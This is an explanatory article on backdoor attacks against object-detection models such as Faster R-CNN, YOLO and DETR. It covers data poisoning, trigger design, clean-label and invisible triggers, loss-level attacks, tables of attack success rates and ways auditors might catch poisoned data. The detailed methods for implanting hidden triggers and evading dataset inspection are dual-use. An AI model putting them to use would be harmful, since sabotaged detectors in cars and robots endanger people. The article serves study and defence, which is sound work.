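# Backdoors in Object-Detection Models: How They Are Implanted, and Whether the Methods Should Be Published

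## What object detectors and backdoors are

An object detector is a machine-learning model that locates and labels the objects in an image. Engineers build detectors into cars, robots and surveillance systems, where other software acts on the output. For example, a car brakes when its detector detects a person ahead. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model while making it. The model works normally until a certain pattern or object, called the trigger, comes into view, and then it makes an error that the attacker chose. Researchers have published ways of implanting backdoors since at least 2017, largely so that others can learn to find and remove them, but attackers can read the same papers.

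### What a detector returns

An object detector takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and returns a list of possible objects. Each entry has a box (a rectangle, given by four numbers for its position and size), a class (one name from a fixed set, such as "person" or "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a photograph of a street with one person on the pavement and one parked car, the list might hold a tall, narrow box with the class "person" and a score of 0.91, and a wide box with the class "car" and a score of 0.97. The raw list usually contains weaker guesses too, and the software discards those that score below a cutoff the user sets, say 0.5.

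To judge whether a box is in the right place, researchers compare it with one that a human annotator drew. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box around the person is 60 pixels wide and 160 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right and 20 too low. The boxes share an area of 50 by 140, or 7,000 square pixels. Each box covers 9,600, so together they cover 9,600 + 9,600 − 7,000 = 12,200, and the IoU is 7,000 / 12,200, about 0.57. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5, according to *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022), so this box counts as a hit, though it would be a miss at a stricter threshold of 0.75.

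The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of returned boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cutoff raises recall but tends to lower precision. The average precision of a class is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, if a test set contains two people and the detector returns three "person" boxes that are right, wrong and right, from most to least confident, precision is 1 at a recall of 1/2 and 2/3 at a recall of 1. The average precision is then about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

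Two versions of the mAP score are in use. Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024) explains that the PASCAL VOC benchmark applies a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 annotated classes, averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and so rewards tighter boxes. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that the five sizes of their company's current detector score between 40.9 and 57.5 on the COCO scale. Both versions average over classes, which matters for security because a detector can fail completely on one class with little change in its score. If an 80-class detector with an average precision of 60 for people stopped finding them altogether, its mAP would fall by 60 / 80, or three quarters of a point.

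### How detectors reach their output

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages. First, a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image, turns the photograph into a coarser map of visual features. A small network then slides over this map and, at every position, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes on whether they contain an object of any kind. A typical image has about 20,000 such boxes. About 2,000 remain after the software removes near-duplicates, and at test time up to 300 of the best go on to the second stage, which assigns each a class or rejects it as background and adjusts its edges. The detector therefore finds the person in the street only if the first stage scores a box around them highly enough as an object and the second stage classifies it as a person.

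One-stage detectors do without the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design that gave the YOLO family its name, in which a single network processes the whole image once. The image is divided into a 7 by 7 grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, 98 in all, and one set of class probabilities. A box's confidence score combines the probability that it holds an object with the expected IoU between it and the true box. The design was faster, but its boxes were less precise and it had trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. Jocher and colleagues, who work for a company that develops YOLO models, say these are now the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry.

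Both designs tend to return several boxes for one object. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) traces this to training, in which engineers match several predictions to each true object and so reward duplicates. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the procedure. For a given class, the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, then repeats this with the remaining boxes until none is left. If the detector returns three boxes for the person in the street, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.60, NMS keeps only the first. When two people stand close together, their boxes may overlap enough for the software to delete one as a duplicate. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026)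 notes that NMS also adds delay and may give unstable results in dense scenes.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for this step with a detector called DETR. DETR passes the feature map through a transformer, a network in which every region of the image can influence the processing of every other. It then fills a fixed number of output slots, each with either a box and a class or "no object". For COCO it uses 100 slots, according to *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023), while an average COCO image contains seven objects. During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot, and the training penalises every other slot that reports an object, so duplicates count as errors. YOLO26 has adopted this one-to-one pairing for its default output, which needs no NMS, but keeps the older scheme in a second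 output that is slightly more accurate. Most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS.

### The two conditions

A model has a backdoor if it performs about as well as an honestly trained model on clean images but makes the error the attacker chose when the trigger is present. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines backdoors in detectors this way. In the notation of *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), let f be the detector, x an image, y its correct annotations, T(x) the same image with the trigger in it, and η(y) the false annotations the attacker wants. A backdoored detector then has f(x) ≈ y and f(T(x)) ≈ η(y).

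The first condition protects the attacker. A buyer will normally test a model on images held back from training, and those images do not contain the trigger. A model that meets the first condition passes this test even if it reliably fails on images with the trigger.

### BadNets

Research on backdoors in detectors goes back to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They examined what could happen when a user pays someone else to train a network or downloads one already trained. In a first test on handwritten digits, the backdoored model's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without a backdoor. They then turned to traffic signs, using Faster R-CNN and 8,612 annotated images of US signs in three groups: stop, speed-limit and warning. They left the network's architecture unchanged and poisoned the training set with falsely labeled images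 of signs that carried a small sticker. They tried three stickers, aiming for a detector that would call a stop sign with one of them on it a speed-limit sign.

| Result (%) | Honest detector | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with sticker classified as speed-limit | not tested | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

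The attack worked more than 90% of the time with every sticker. The claimed drop in clean accuracy of less than 1% is correct for the yellow square on average, but the bomb picture lowered accuracy by almost three points on average and by twelve on speed-limit signs. A buyer who checked each class separately would have had some reason to be suspicious.

In a second version, the backdoor was meant to make the detector misclassify any sign with the sticker. Accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. The detector without the backdoor also lost accuracy on these signs, from 90.0% to 82.0%, because a sticker hides part of a sign and makes it look odd. Any measurement of a backdoor's effect needs this comparison, because the sticker would have caused some of the errors even without a backdoor.

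Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One sign is a demonstration and no more. Their last experiment has wider consequences: they retrained part of the backdoored US model on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user might who had downloaded it. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs, slightly better than an honest counterpart at 72.7%, and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, against the counterpart's 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in weakened form. (The drop of 25% in the paper's abstract belongs to a version in which they had amplified the backdoor, at some cost in clean accuracy.)

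All these figures are classification accuracies, so they show how the detector labeled signs but not whether a backdoor could make it miss a sign or detect one where there was none. Five years later, Chan and colleagues still described backdoor attacks on object detection as unexplored.

### What is not a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input altered to cause an error in a model that has not been tampered with. The attacker has to find a pattern that exploits weaknesses the model already has, whereas someone making a backdoor can choose any pattern and train the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues therefore expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of an image and treat them specially.

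Poisoning, the corruption of training data, is one way to implant a backdoor, but much poisoning only makes a model less accurate. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. An ordinary test set would expose that model, so it fails the first condition for a backdoor, which is that the model performs normally on ordinary inputs.

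Accidental shortcuts are harder to separate from backdoors. If every person in the training images stands on a building site, a detector may rely on helmets and miss people without them. Similarly, a detector trained on data with nobody in long robes may miss people who wear them. If the test data came from the same source, this detector still scores well on it, so the first condition holds. The robe also acts much like a trigger. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) lists "a specific accessory" as a possible trigger.

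By the definition this detector still has no backdoor, because nobody chose the error. The strength of the effect may offer a clue. A gap in the data only leaves the model with less training on some cases, so one would expect a patchy decline, like the honest detector's eight-point drop on stickered signs. Training towards an error can produce a result close to the backdoored detector's 1.3%. But the difference is one of degree, and an accidental shortcut could also have a strong effect. If a contractor had left out the people in robes on purpose, the data would be the same and the model could have identical weights, but it would have a backdoor. The definition therefore depends partly on a model's history, which nobody can read from the model file. An inspector who finds a pattern that reliably causes errors has found a defect worth repairing, whether or not there was an attacker. The US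 research programme TrojAI calls the accidental kind "natural" Trojans.

### Why a detector can fail in more ways than a classifier

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, so an attacker can only make that label wrong. A detector returns a list of objects, so an attacker can add an entry, delete one, or change the class of one object or of every object in the image. Chan and colleagues built attacks of each kind. The attacker can also choose which objects to target, since a single training image in COCO contains up to 63. The trigger may be on the object it affects or elsewhere in the scene.

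The same error can also arise at different points in the detector. Faster R-CNN can fail to detect the person in the street because its first stage proposes no box there, its second stage classifies the box as background, the score falls below the cutoff, or NMS discards the box as a duplicate of a neighbour's. A defence that checks only the class scores would miss some of these failures.

Detectors are still not easy to backdoor. Chan and colleagues point out that the model has to learn how the trigger relates to several objects at once, and that detectors have more parts than classifiers. Liu and colleagues add that a trigger in front of a real camera changes in size, position and angle, which makes it harder to train the model to respond consistently.

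### Where an attacker can get in

To implant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data, the training process or the finished model file. Chan and colleagues assume the least access. Their attacker alters a small part of a dataset and publishes it, and a user trains a model on it without knowing about the change. The attacker has no control over the training and cannot adjust it if the model fails to learn the backdoor.

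A contractor who runs the training has far more freedom. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, the contractor may add images, change the training settings or set the model's weights directly, as long as the model keeps the agreed architecture and passes the buyer's accuracy test. Such outsourcing is common because large networks are expensive to train. An attacker with access only to the model file may also succeed by uploading a backdoored model to a public repository or substituting it for a clean one. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found that the usual ways of obtaining pre-trained models often made such a substitution possible.

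## Implanting a backdoor through the training data

An attacker who can alter only the training data must choose a trigger and change images or annotations before anyone trains a detector on them. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), this kind of data poisoning is the main route for backdoor attacks.

In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker can neither see nor change the training loss, the training schedule or the model's structure. The attacker controls only the trigger, the annotations and the poisoning rate, which is the share of training images altered. After training, the attacker must get the trigger into the detector's input, either by placing an object in a camera's view or by altering an image before the detector processes it.

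### Why ordinary training learns the backdoor

Training adjusts a detector's weights, θ, to lower a loss, L. The loss is a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from the annotations, and for detectors it usually adds a penalty for wrong classes to a penalty for badly placed boxes. Liu and colleagues write training on a poisoned dataset as

min over θ of: Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(T(x)), η(y)) over the poisoned images

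where T again adds the trigger and η replaces the true annotations with false ones. The user never writes down two sums. Their software adds up the loss over all the images it has, and the total splits into two parts only for someone who knows which images the attacker changed.

The two parts require different behaviour, but they hardly conflict, because the trigger marks the images to which the false annotations apply. If the attacker deleted the boxes around some people without adding a trigger, the model would see similar people with and without boxes, and would probably become a little less confident about all of them. With a trigger, the deletions follow a rule that the network can learn with little effect on its other detections.

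Whether learning the backdoor lowers the average training loss depends on the poisoning rate. If the rate is ρ, the average loss is (1 − ρ) times the average on clean images plus ρ times the average on poisoned ones. For example, one detector might ignore the trigger and have a loss of 1 on clean images and 5 on poisoned ones, while another has learned the backdoor and has losses of 1.05 and 1. At a rate of 10%, the first averages 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the second 0.945 + 0.1 = 1.045, so training favours the backdoor. At 1%, the averages are 1.04 and 1.0495, so the detector without the backdoor has a slightly lower loss.

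Those losses are invented, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, measured a similar effect. They trained the detector YOLOv5 to miss every object in images with a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the trigger cut its mAP from 54.7 to 8.5. At 1%, the mAP fell only from 56.6 to 54.5, and an unpoisoned detector lost almost exactly as much, so the backdoor had not formed. The threshold varies between attacks, though, and some of those described below worked at far lower rates.

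### Four kinds of false annotation

The BadDet attacks of Chan and colleagues differ in how they falsify the annotations. Suppose the street photograph with one person and one parked car is 640 pixels wide and 480 high. Its annotation list has one entry per object, giving the object's class and the coordinates of its box's left, top, right and bottom edges. The attacker's target class is "person", as in Chan and colleagues' main experiments.

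| Attack | Place of the trigger | Annotation list |
|---|---|---|
| None | no trigger | person (200, 180, 260, 340); car (340, 220, 560, 340) |
| Generation | on the empty road | person (200, 180, 260, 340); car (340, 220, 560, 340); person (80, 300, 120, 400) |
| Regional misclassification | on the car | person (200, 180, 260, 340); person (340, 220, 560, 340) |
| Global misclassification | one place in the image | person (200, 180, 260, 340); person (340, 220, 560, 340) |
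| Disappearance | on the person | car (340, 220, 560, 340) |

In a generation attack, the extra entry labels the trigger itself as a person. The trained detector then reports a person wherever the trigger appears. Chan and colleagues give the example of a phantom person on a motorway that makes a self-driving car brake. This is the simplest of the four attacks for the model to learn, since it only has to recognise one fixed pattern, regardless of the rest of the image.

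Regional misclassification leaves the car's box in place and changes its class to "person". The model learns to label any object with the trigger on it as a person, so the trained detector puts a "person" box around the whole car. The model still has to find the car's edges, so it cannot rely on the trigger alone.

The annotation list for global misclassification is the same as for the regional attack. The only difference is that the training image has one trigger in total instead of one for each car. The model therefore has to learn that a pattern in one part of the image changes the class of objects elsewhere. If a second car stood at the far end of the street without a trigger, a detector with the regional backdoor should still label it a car, while one with the global backdoor should label it a person.

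For a disappearance attack, the attacker deletes the entry for the person with the trigger. Training treats any part of an image without a box as background, so the model learns to give people with the trigger a low score. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) had used this method a few months earlier, with about 500 images in which every person had a box except the one wearing the trigger.

### What BadDet achieved

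Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on COCO and on VOC2007, a smaller PASCAL VOC collection with 20 classes. For the disappearance attack, they used a larger set combining two years of PASCAL VOC instead of VOC2007. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the mAP on clean images in brackets. The ASR is the share of triggered test cases in which the intended error occurs. Both figures are percentages, and the mAP uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

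| Attack | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10 | 98.1 (69.6) | 95.4 (38.6) | 98.3 (78.7) | 95.8 (54.1) |
| Regional misclassification | 30 | 88.2 (67.2) | 62.8 (36.1) | 75.7 (74.8) | 59.4 (53.4) |
| Global misclassification | 30 | 61.5 (66.4) | 47.4 (35.3) | 75.7 (73.2) | 48.5 (52.4) |
| Disappearance | 20 | 67.3 (76.7) | 80.0 (36.9) | 55.3 (78.2) | 57.4 (53.9) |

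Generation almost always worked. The phantom boxes had an average confidence above 0.95, so raising the cutoff would not remove them. The other three attacks were much less reliable, and global misclassification failed more than half the time on COCO. Chan and colleagues attribute the weaker results for regional misclassification on COCO to its many small objects, which the detector often misses anyway. They think disappearance is harder than generation because the trigger has to cancel out the features of a real person who is still in the picture.

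Chan and colleagues write that the global attack always had a lower ASR than the regional one on the same detector and dataset, but the table gives 75.7 for both with YOLOv3 on VOC2007. The global attack's 75.7 may be a copying error, because the average precision for the false class fell from 70.5 in the regional attack to 53.0 in the global one.

Few of the objects disappeared just because the triggers covered them. When Chan and colleagues tested the same triggers on detectors without a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the objects disappeared. They counted an object as having disappeared if its score fell below 0.5, which could have included near misses, but more than 80% of the objects that disappeared scored under 0.15.

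The attacks' effect on clean accuracy is less certain. Chan and colleagues report that it fell by less than 10% in every case, which is a loose bound. The detectors with a generation backdoor are a rough baseline. On VOC2007, YOLOv3 scored 78.7 with the generation backdoor and 73.2 with the global one. A buyer who knew YOLOv3's usual score on this dataset might ask about a gap of more than five points.

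The detector's failure to find people barely lowered its mAP. When Chan and colleagues put triggers on the people in the COCO test images, Faster R-CNN's average precision for people fell from 56.8 to 11.2, but its mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

The choice of target also limits the attacker. When Chan and colleagues changed the target class from "person" to "sheep", the three other attacks on Faster R-CNN worked about as well as before, but the ASR for disappearance fell from 67.3% to 37.2%. Few training images contain sheep, and the poisoning rate in this test was only 1%. An attacker who wants to hide a rare kind of object has few images to poison.

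### Making any object disappear

Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack hides one class, whereas Luo and colleagues wanted the detector to miss any object with the trigger on it, whether a person, a bear or a stop sign. They picked objects at random, added the trigger and shrank each object's annotated box to zero width and height. They used a poisoning rate of 5%, a quarter of Chan and colleagues' rate for disappearance. The mAP figures in the table use COCO's own, stricter scale.

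| Detector | Honest, clean images | Backdoored, clean images | Honest, triggered images | Backdoored, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 36.9 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 13.5 |

Scores on clean images fell by a point or less, and detectors without a backdoor still performed well on triggered images. The backdoored detectors lost most of their accuracy on triggered images but still found some of the objects. Luo and colleagues report mAP but not ASR, so readers can't directly compare their attack's success with that of Chan and colleagues. Luo and colleagues also stuck a printed trigger on a few real objects, including scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. The detector missed the marked objects, but they published only example pictures from this test and no success rate.

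Raising the poisoning rate made the backdoor stronger and lowered accuracy on clean images, so the attacker has to trade one against the other.

Luo and colleagues say that someone checking the dataset would not notice the missing boxes, because annotators often forget a box, especially in crowded images. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) say that Chan and colleagues' attacks are easy to spot, because an inspector can see that the number of annotated objects differs from the number in the picture. Neither group tested this with real inspectors. Luo and colleagues are probably right about a single image, since one missing box could be an ordinary mistake. But the missing boxes in a poisoned dataset all belong to objects with the same pattern on them, so an inspector who compared the omissions would have a good chance of seeing it.

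A short script would catch the version that Luo and colleagues used by listing every box with no width or height, since such a box cannot describe a visible object. The script would not catch the attack if the entry were deleted, as Chan and colleagues did. To find deleted entries, a reviewer could run an independently trained detector over the dataset and look at confident detections that have no matching annotation. Comparing the detections with the annotations should also reveal phantom people and cars annotated as people, provided that the second detector does not have the same backdoor.

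### Clean-label attacks

Cheng and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch between image and annotation with a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters images but leaves every annotation unchanged. To make objects disappear, they put the trigger in parts of the image that contain no annotated object, so that the detector learns to treat it as background. To make the detector detect objects that aren't there, they put the trigger on objects of the target class, so that the detector learns it as a feature of that class.

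In the two-part loss, η(y) is then y, so both sums reward correct answers. The training data never includes an object that has a trigger but no box. The model learns from triggers on empty ground, and what it learns carries over to a trigger on a person. Cheng and colleagues found that the first stage of Faster R-CNN gave a low score to an object with the trigger on it.

| Detector | Honest mAP | Disappearance: ASR (clean mAP) | Generation: ASR (clean mAP) |
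|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 44.3 | 93.5 (43.6) | 99.1 (43.4) |
| YOLOv8 | 53.9 | 85.9 (53.6) | 96.3 (53.4) |
| DETR | 39.9 | 50.7 (39.1) | 94.2 (39.3) |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.3 | 77.0 (40.1) | 91.9 (40.2) |

These results on COCO are strong, and Cheng and colleagues tested the attacks carefully. They placed triggers only on objects that the same detector had found without a trigger, and only on objects at least five times as wide and as high as the trigger. Detectors without a backdoor missed between 1.6% and 6.6% of the objects under the same conditions. The backdoors in a COCO-trained detector also worked on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, where both attacks had an ASR above 90%.

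For the disappearance attack, Cheng and colleagues altered 10% of the training images for the two YOLO models but 100% for DETR and Faster R-CNN. An attacker who can change every image has far more control over the dataset than one who can only slip in a few. The abstract claims more than 92% success at a poisoning rate of 5%, which holds for disappearance with YOLOv3. At 1%, the ASR for that detector was 43.9%.

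The generation attack poisoned 0.16% of COCO's 118,000 training images, or fewer than 200. However, the target class was "hair dryer", and Cheng and colleagues altered every image that contained one, so the poisoning rate within the class was 100%. They got similar results with toasters and scissors, which are also uncommon in COCO. They warn of phantom pedestrians, but people appear in a much larger share of the images, and they did not report what happens when an attacker alters only a small part of a common class.

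Someone who compares boxes with objects will find nothing wrong in such a dataset, and neither will a script that looks for impossible boxes or an independent detector that looks for missing ones. But the trigger in the main experiments was an opaque patch, with five patches in each image for disappearance, so a reviewer who examined the pictures rather than the annotations would see it. A program that searches for the same small pattern in many unrelated photographs should find it too, but Cheng and colleagues did not try one.

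An attacker can also change only the annotations and leave the pixels alone. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the attacker searches the dataset for images in which two objects already stand in a certain spatial relation, which serves as the trigger, and then relabels objects in those images or deletes their annotations. A search for odd patches should find nothing, but comparing the boxes with the objects could expose the attack. The attack works only above a poisoning rate of 0.9%, so the dataset must happen to contain enough suitable images.

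*TransCAB* (2022) described a clean-label backdoor attack on object detection about a year before Cheng and colleagues presented what they call the first. It assumes that a curator inspects the images by eye before training. It reported an ASR above 80% for disappearance after altering 20 of 14,041 images (0.14%). Its attacker must know more than Cheng and colleagues' attacker, because the method relies on certain settings of the user's software.

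### Invisible triggers

A reviewer who looks for odd patches would miss an invisible trigger. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) used pixel changes too faint to notice. Across Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, the attack success rate was 98.3–99.9% for disappearance, 95.0–96.5% for misclassification and 87.1–95.2% for generation. The mAP on clean images fell by at most 1.2 points.

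These figures are weak evidence of what an attacker can do with data alone, because Shin assumes an attacker who runs the whole training procedure and hands over the finished model. That attacker can optimise the trigger and the detector together and directly set the weight of each part of the loss, whereas someone who only poisons data can influence those parts' balance only through the poisoning rate. In Shin's setting the user never receives the training data, so checking a dataset would not help.

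If an attacker did release images of this kind with their annotations, the invisibility would hide the changes to the images but not those to the annotations. Shin's attacks delete, change or add annotations just as BadDet's do, and a reviewer could still compare the boxes with the objects. Shin also points out that a faint change confined to one region can look unnatural against its surroundings, particularly on a plain background.

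Li and colleagues tested invisible triggers with an attacker who controls only the training data. They trained the detector on images with an invisible trigger and then activated the backdoor with a different, visible one, so someone inspecting the training images would not learn what the trigger looks like in use. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the visible trigger reduced YOLOv5's mAP from 54.7 to 16.4, and the invisible one reduced it to 8.5. YOLOv7 was more vulnerable, and each trigger reduced its mAP to below 1.

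Invisible triggers often leave fine-grained traces that a program can detect, and Li and colleagues designed theirs not to. But they also set the false boxes to zero width and height, so the same short script that would catch Luo and colleagues' attack would also catch theirs.

Faint triggers are also hard for cameras to capture, Liu and colleagues note, so they suit an attacker who can edit the image file better than one who has to put something in the street. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for using a visible trigger in the second step.

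### Who could alter the data, and how much of it

Detection datasets take a lot of work to build because someone has to draw a box around every object in every image, so their makers often bring in outsiders. *TransCAB* names four ways poisoned images could enter: hired annotators, volunteers who contribute data, pictures collected automatically from the web, and malicious insiders. The makers of FLIC, a dataset of images of people, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk annotate it. Curators then rejected unsuitable images, such as those in which a person was partly hidden. ImageNet combined pictures from the web with crowdsourced annotations.

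A crowdworker controls the annotations of the images they receive but usually not the images themselves, so they could leave out boxes but would need a trigger that is already in the pictures. Someone who posts photographs online in the hope that a dataset maker will collect them controls the images but not the annotations, so only a clean-label attack would work for them. A volunteer who submits annotated photographs controls both, but only for a small part of the dataset.

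Most of the experiments use poisoning rates that people in these positions could not reach. On the 118,000 COCO training images that Cheng and colleagues used, a 5% rate means poisoning 5,900 images, and the 30% rate of BadDet's misclassification attacks means poisoning more than 35,000. In *BadDet+* (2026), existing attacks still failed in some cases even after a substantial increase in the poisoning rate.

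High poisoning rates also make an audit easier. If 5% of the images are poisoned, a curator who draws 60 at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95^60). With 20 poisoned images among 14,041, as in *TransCAB*, a curator would have to draw about 500 for a 50% chance. In both cases the curator must also recognise the image as altered, which *TransCAB* set out to prevent.

*TransCAB* also tested an existing program that automatically detects the kind of manipulation the paper used. At one setting, the program missed 44.1% of the altered images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The paper describes the program as ineffective, but at that setting it would find, on average, about 11 of 20 altered images in a dataset, which is more than enough to tell a curator that someone has tampered with the data.

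Low rates also make the outcome less predictable for the attacker. *TransCAB* trained ten YOLOv4 detectors, each with a different random choice of 20 altered images, and the ASR was 94% for one and 59% for another. Altered images that worked well against YOLOv4 produced an ASR of only 36% against another detector, CenterNet. An attacker who cannot see the training would not know which result they had got. The altered images also came from the same six kinds of scene as the test videos, so the backdoor might work less well in other kinds of scene.

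That leaves attackers who control a whole dataset, such as a data supplier or someone who offers an altered copy of a public dataset for download. They can choose any poisoning rate and change images and annotations together, so they can carry out all of the data-only attacks. Chan and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. Users of a well-known dataset such as COCO can easily avoid an altered copy by downloading the dataset from its original publisher or comparing their files with the original. But a company that buys newly collected images from a supplier has no original to compare them with.

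## Implanting a backdoor through the training process or the model file

An attacker who trains the detector can do everything a data supplier can, and also chooses the training objective. The user usually receives only the finished model, and so has no dataset to check.

### What control of the training adds

An attacker who only poisons data cannot be sure that the user's model will learn the backdoor, and results in *TransCAB* varied widely between detectors. An attacker who runs the training can measure how well the backdoor works, retrain if it works poorly, and hand over only the best model.

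This attacker can also change how much the poisoned images count in the loss. In the earlier example with invented losses, a poisoning rate of 1% was too low because the detector that ignored the trigger had an average loss of 1.04 and the backdoored one had 1.0495. If the attacker counts each poisoned image twice, the totals become 1.09 and 1.0595, so training now favours the backdoored detector without any extra poisoned images.

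### Making the backdoor a training goal

Control of the loss also lets an attacker train a detector to behave in ways that annotations can't express. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues use this in *BadDet+* to fix a flaw in Chan and colleagues' regional misclassification attack. A detector with that backdoor often puts two boxes around a car with the trigger on it, one labeled "person" and one still labeled "car". NMS runs on each class separately, so it keeps both. The attack counts as a success because the "person" box is there, but a braking system would still receive the "car" box.

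BadDet+ adds a penalty to the detector's ordinary loss. The penalty applies when a predicted box overlaps strongly with an object that has the trigger on it and the detector still confidently gives that object its true class. It rises steeply with the detector's confidence. This discourages the detector from classifying triggered objects correctly. For example, if one car on a street has the trigger, the penalty applies to a confident "car" box around that car but not to boxes around the others.

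The wrong answer comes from the ordinary loss and the false annotations, not from the penalty. The detector learns to classify the car as a person if the attacker has relabeled it that way, or not to detect the car at all if the attacker has deleted its annotation.

A detector has to decide whether each candidate box contains an object. Faster R-CNN has an explicit "background" class for boxes that don't, and other detectors treat a box as background if its scores are low for every class. Dunnett and colleagues can therefore treat hiding a car as misclassifying it as background, and use the same penalty for disappearance and misclassification attacks.

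In Dunnett and colleagues' test of misclassification attacks on COCO, Faster R-CNN still detected the true class of 44.7% of triggered objects under the older attack and 3.2% under BadDet+. The penalty does not always improve the attack, since plain poisoning worked better for misclassification on YOLOv5. It also does not apply to generation attacks, which have no true class to suppress.

BadDet+ requires more access than BadDet, but the attacker doesn't necessarily have to train a detector from scratch. Dunnett and colleagues started from existing weights and trained them further. Someone with a modest computing budget could do this to a public model and upload the result under a similar name.

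### Scene-level attacks

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) aimed to disable the whole detector with a single trigger placed anywhere in the image. Chan and colleagues' global misclassification also affected the entire scene, but changed only the objects' classes. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the training and alters a small share of the images. The attacker changes the loss on triggered images instead of the annotations, which stay correct.

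The attack has two versions, SPONGE and BLINDING. SPONGE floods the output with false detections. Its loss rewards the detector for treating background as objects, for being confident about them and for drawing small boxes, which overlap less, so NMS keeps them. BLINDING instead rewards the detector for treating everything as background. The table gives mAP on COCO's stricter scale.

| Detector and dataset | Honest: clean / triggered | SPONGE: clean / triggered | BLINDING: clean / triggered |
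|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.4 / 33.2 | 35.8 / 0.4 | 36.0 / 6.6 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 35.3 / 32.6 | 34.5 / 2.1 | 34.1 / 8.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 49.8 / 46.6 | 47.9 / 0.6 | 48.2 / 11.1 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 52.7 / 50.3 | 50.4 / 3.6 | 50.1 / 13.5 |

Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points. On triggered images, both attacks reduced the score to near zero, but for different reasons. BLINDING makes the detector miss most objects, while under SPONGE it may still find many of them but produces so many false boxes that precision drops sharply.

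Zhang and colleagues ran earlier attacks for comparison, and the best of them lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO to 11.7. Those attacks only altered data, so some of SPONGE's advantage probably comes from its greater access.

SPONGE also slows the detector down. NMS compares each box it keeps with all the boxes that remain, so n boxes that don't overlap need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. This growth is quadratic, not factorial as Zhang and colleagues call it. They report that processing a triggered image took roughly 7 to 10 times as long, averaged over three devices, but the slow CPU dominates that average. On the fastest graphics card, the time for YOLOv5 on COCO rose from 5.1 to 114.3 milliseconds, a factor of 22, so the detector processed 8.7 images per second instead of 196. At that speed, it would have to skip more than two thirds of the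 frames from a camera that records 30 per second.

Both detectors in these tests use NMS. DETR does not, so it should not slow down in this way, although an attacker might still fill its output slots with false objects.

The trigger can be an ordinary object. In a physical test, a basketball activated the backdoor in YOLOv5 in about three quarters of the camera frames, averaged over different angles and distances of one to five metres.

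### Choosing the effect after training

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses the error during training. Lu, Shan and colleagues (*AnywhereDoor*, 2025) built a backdoor whose effect the attacker can choose later. The attacker fully controls the training and then distributes the model, for example through a model zoo (a public collection of trained models).

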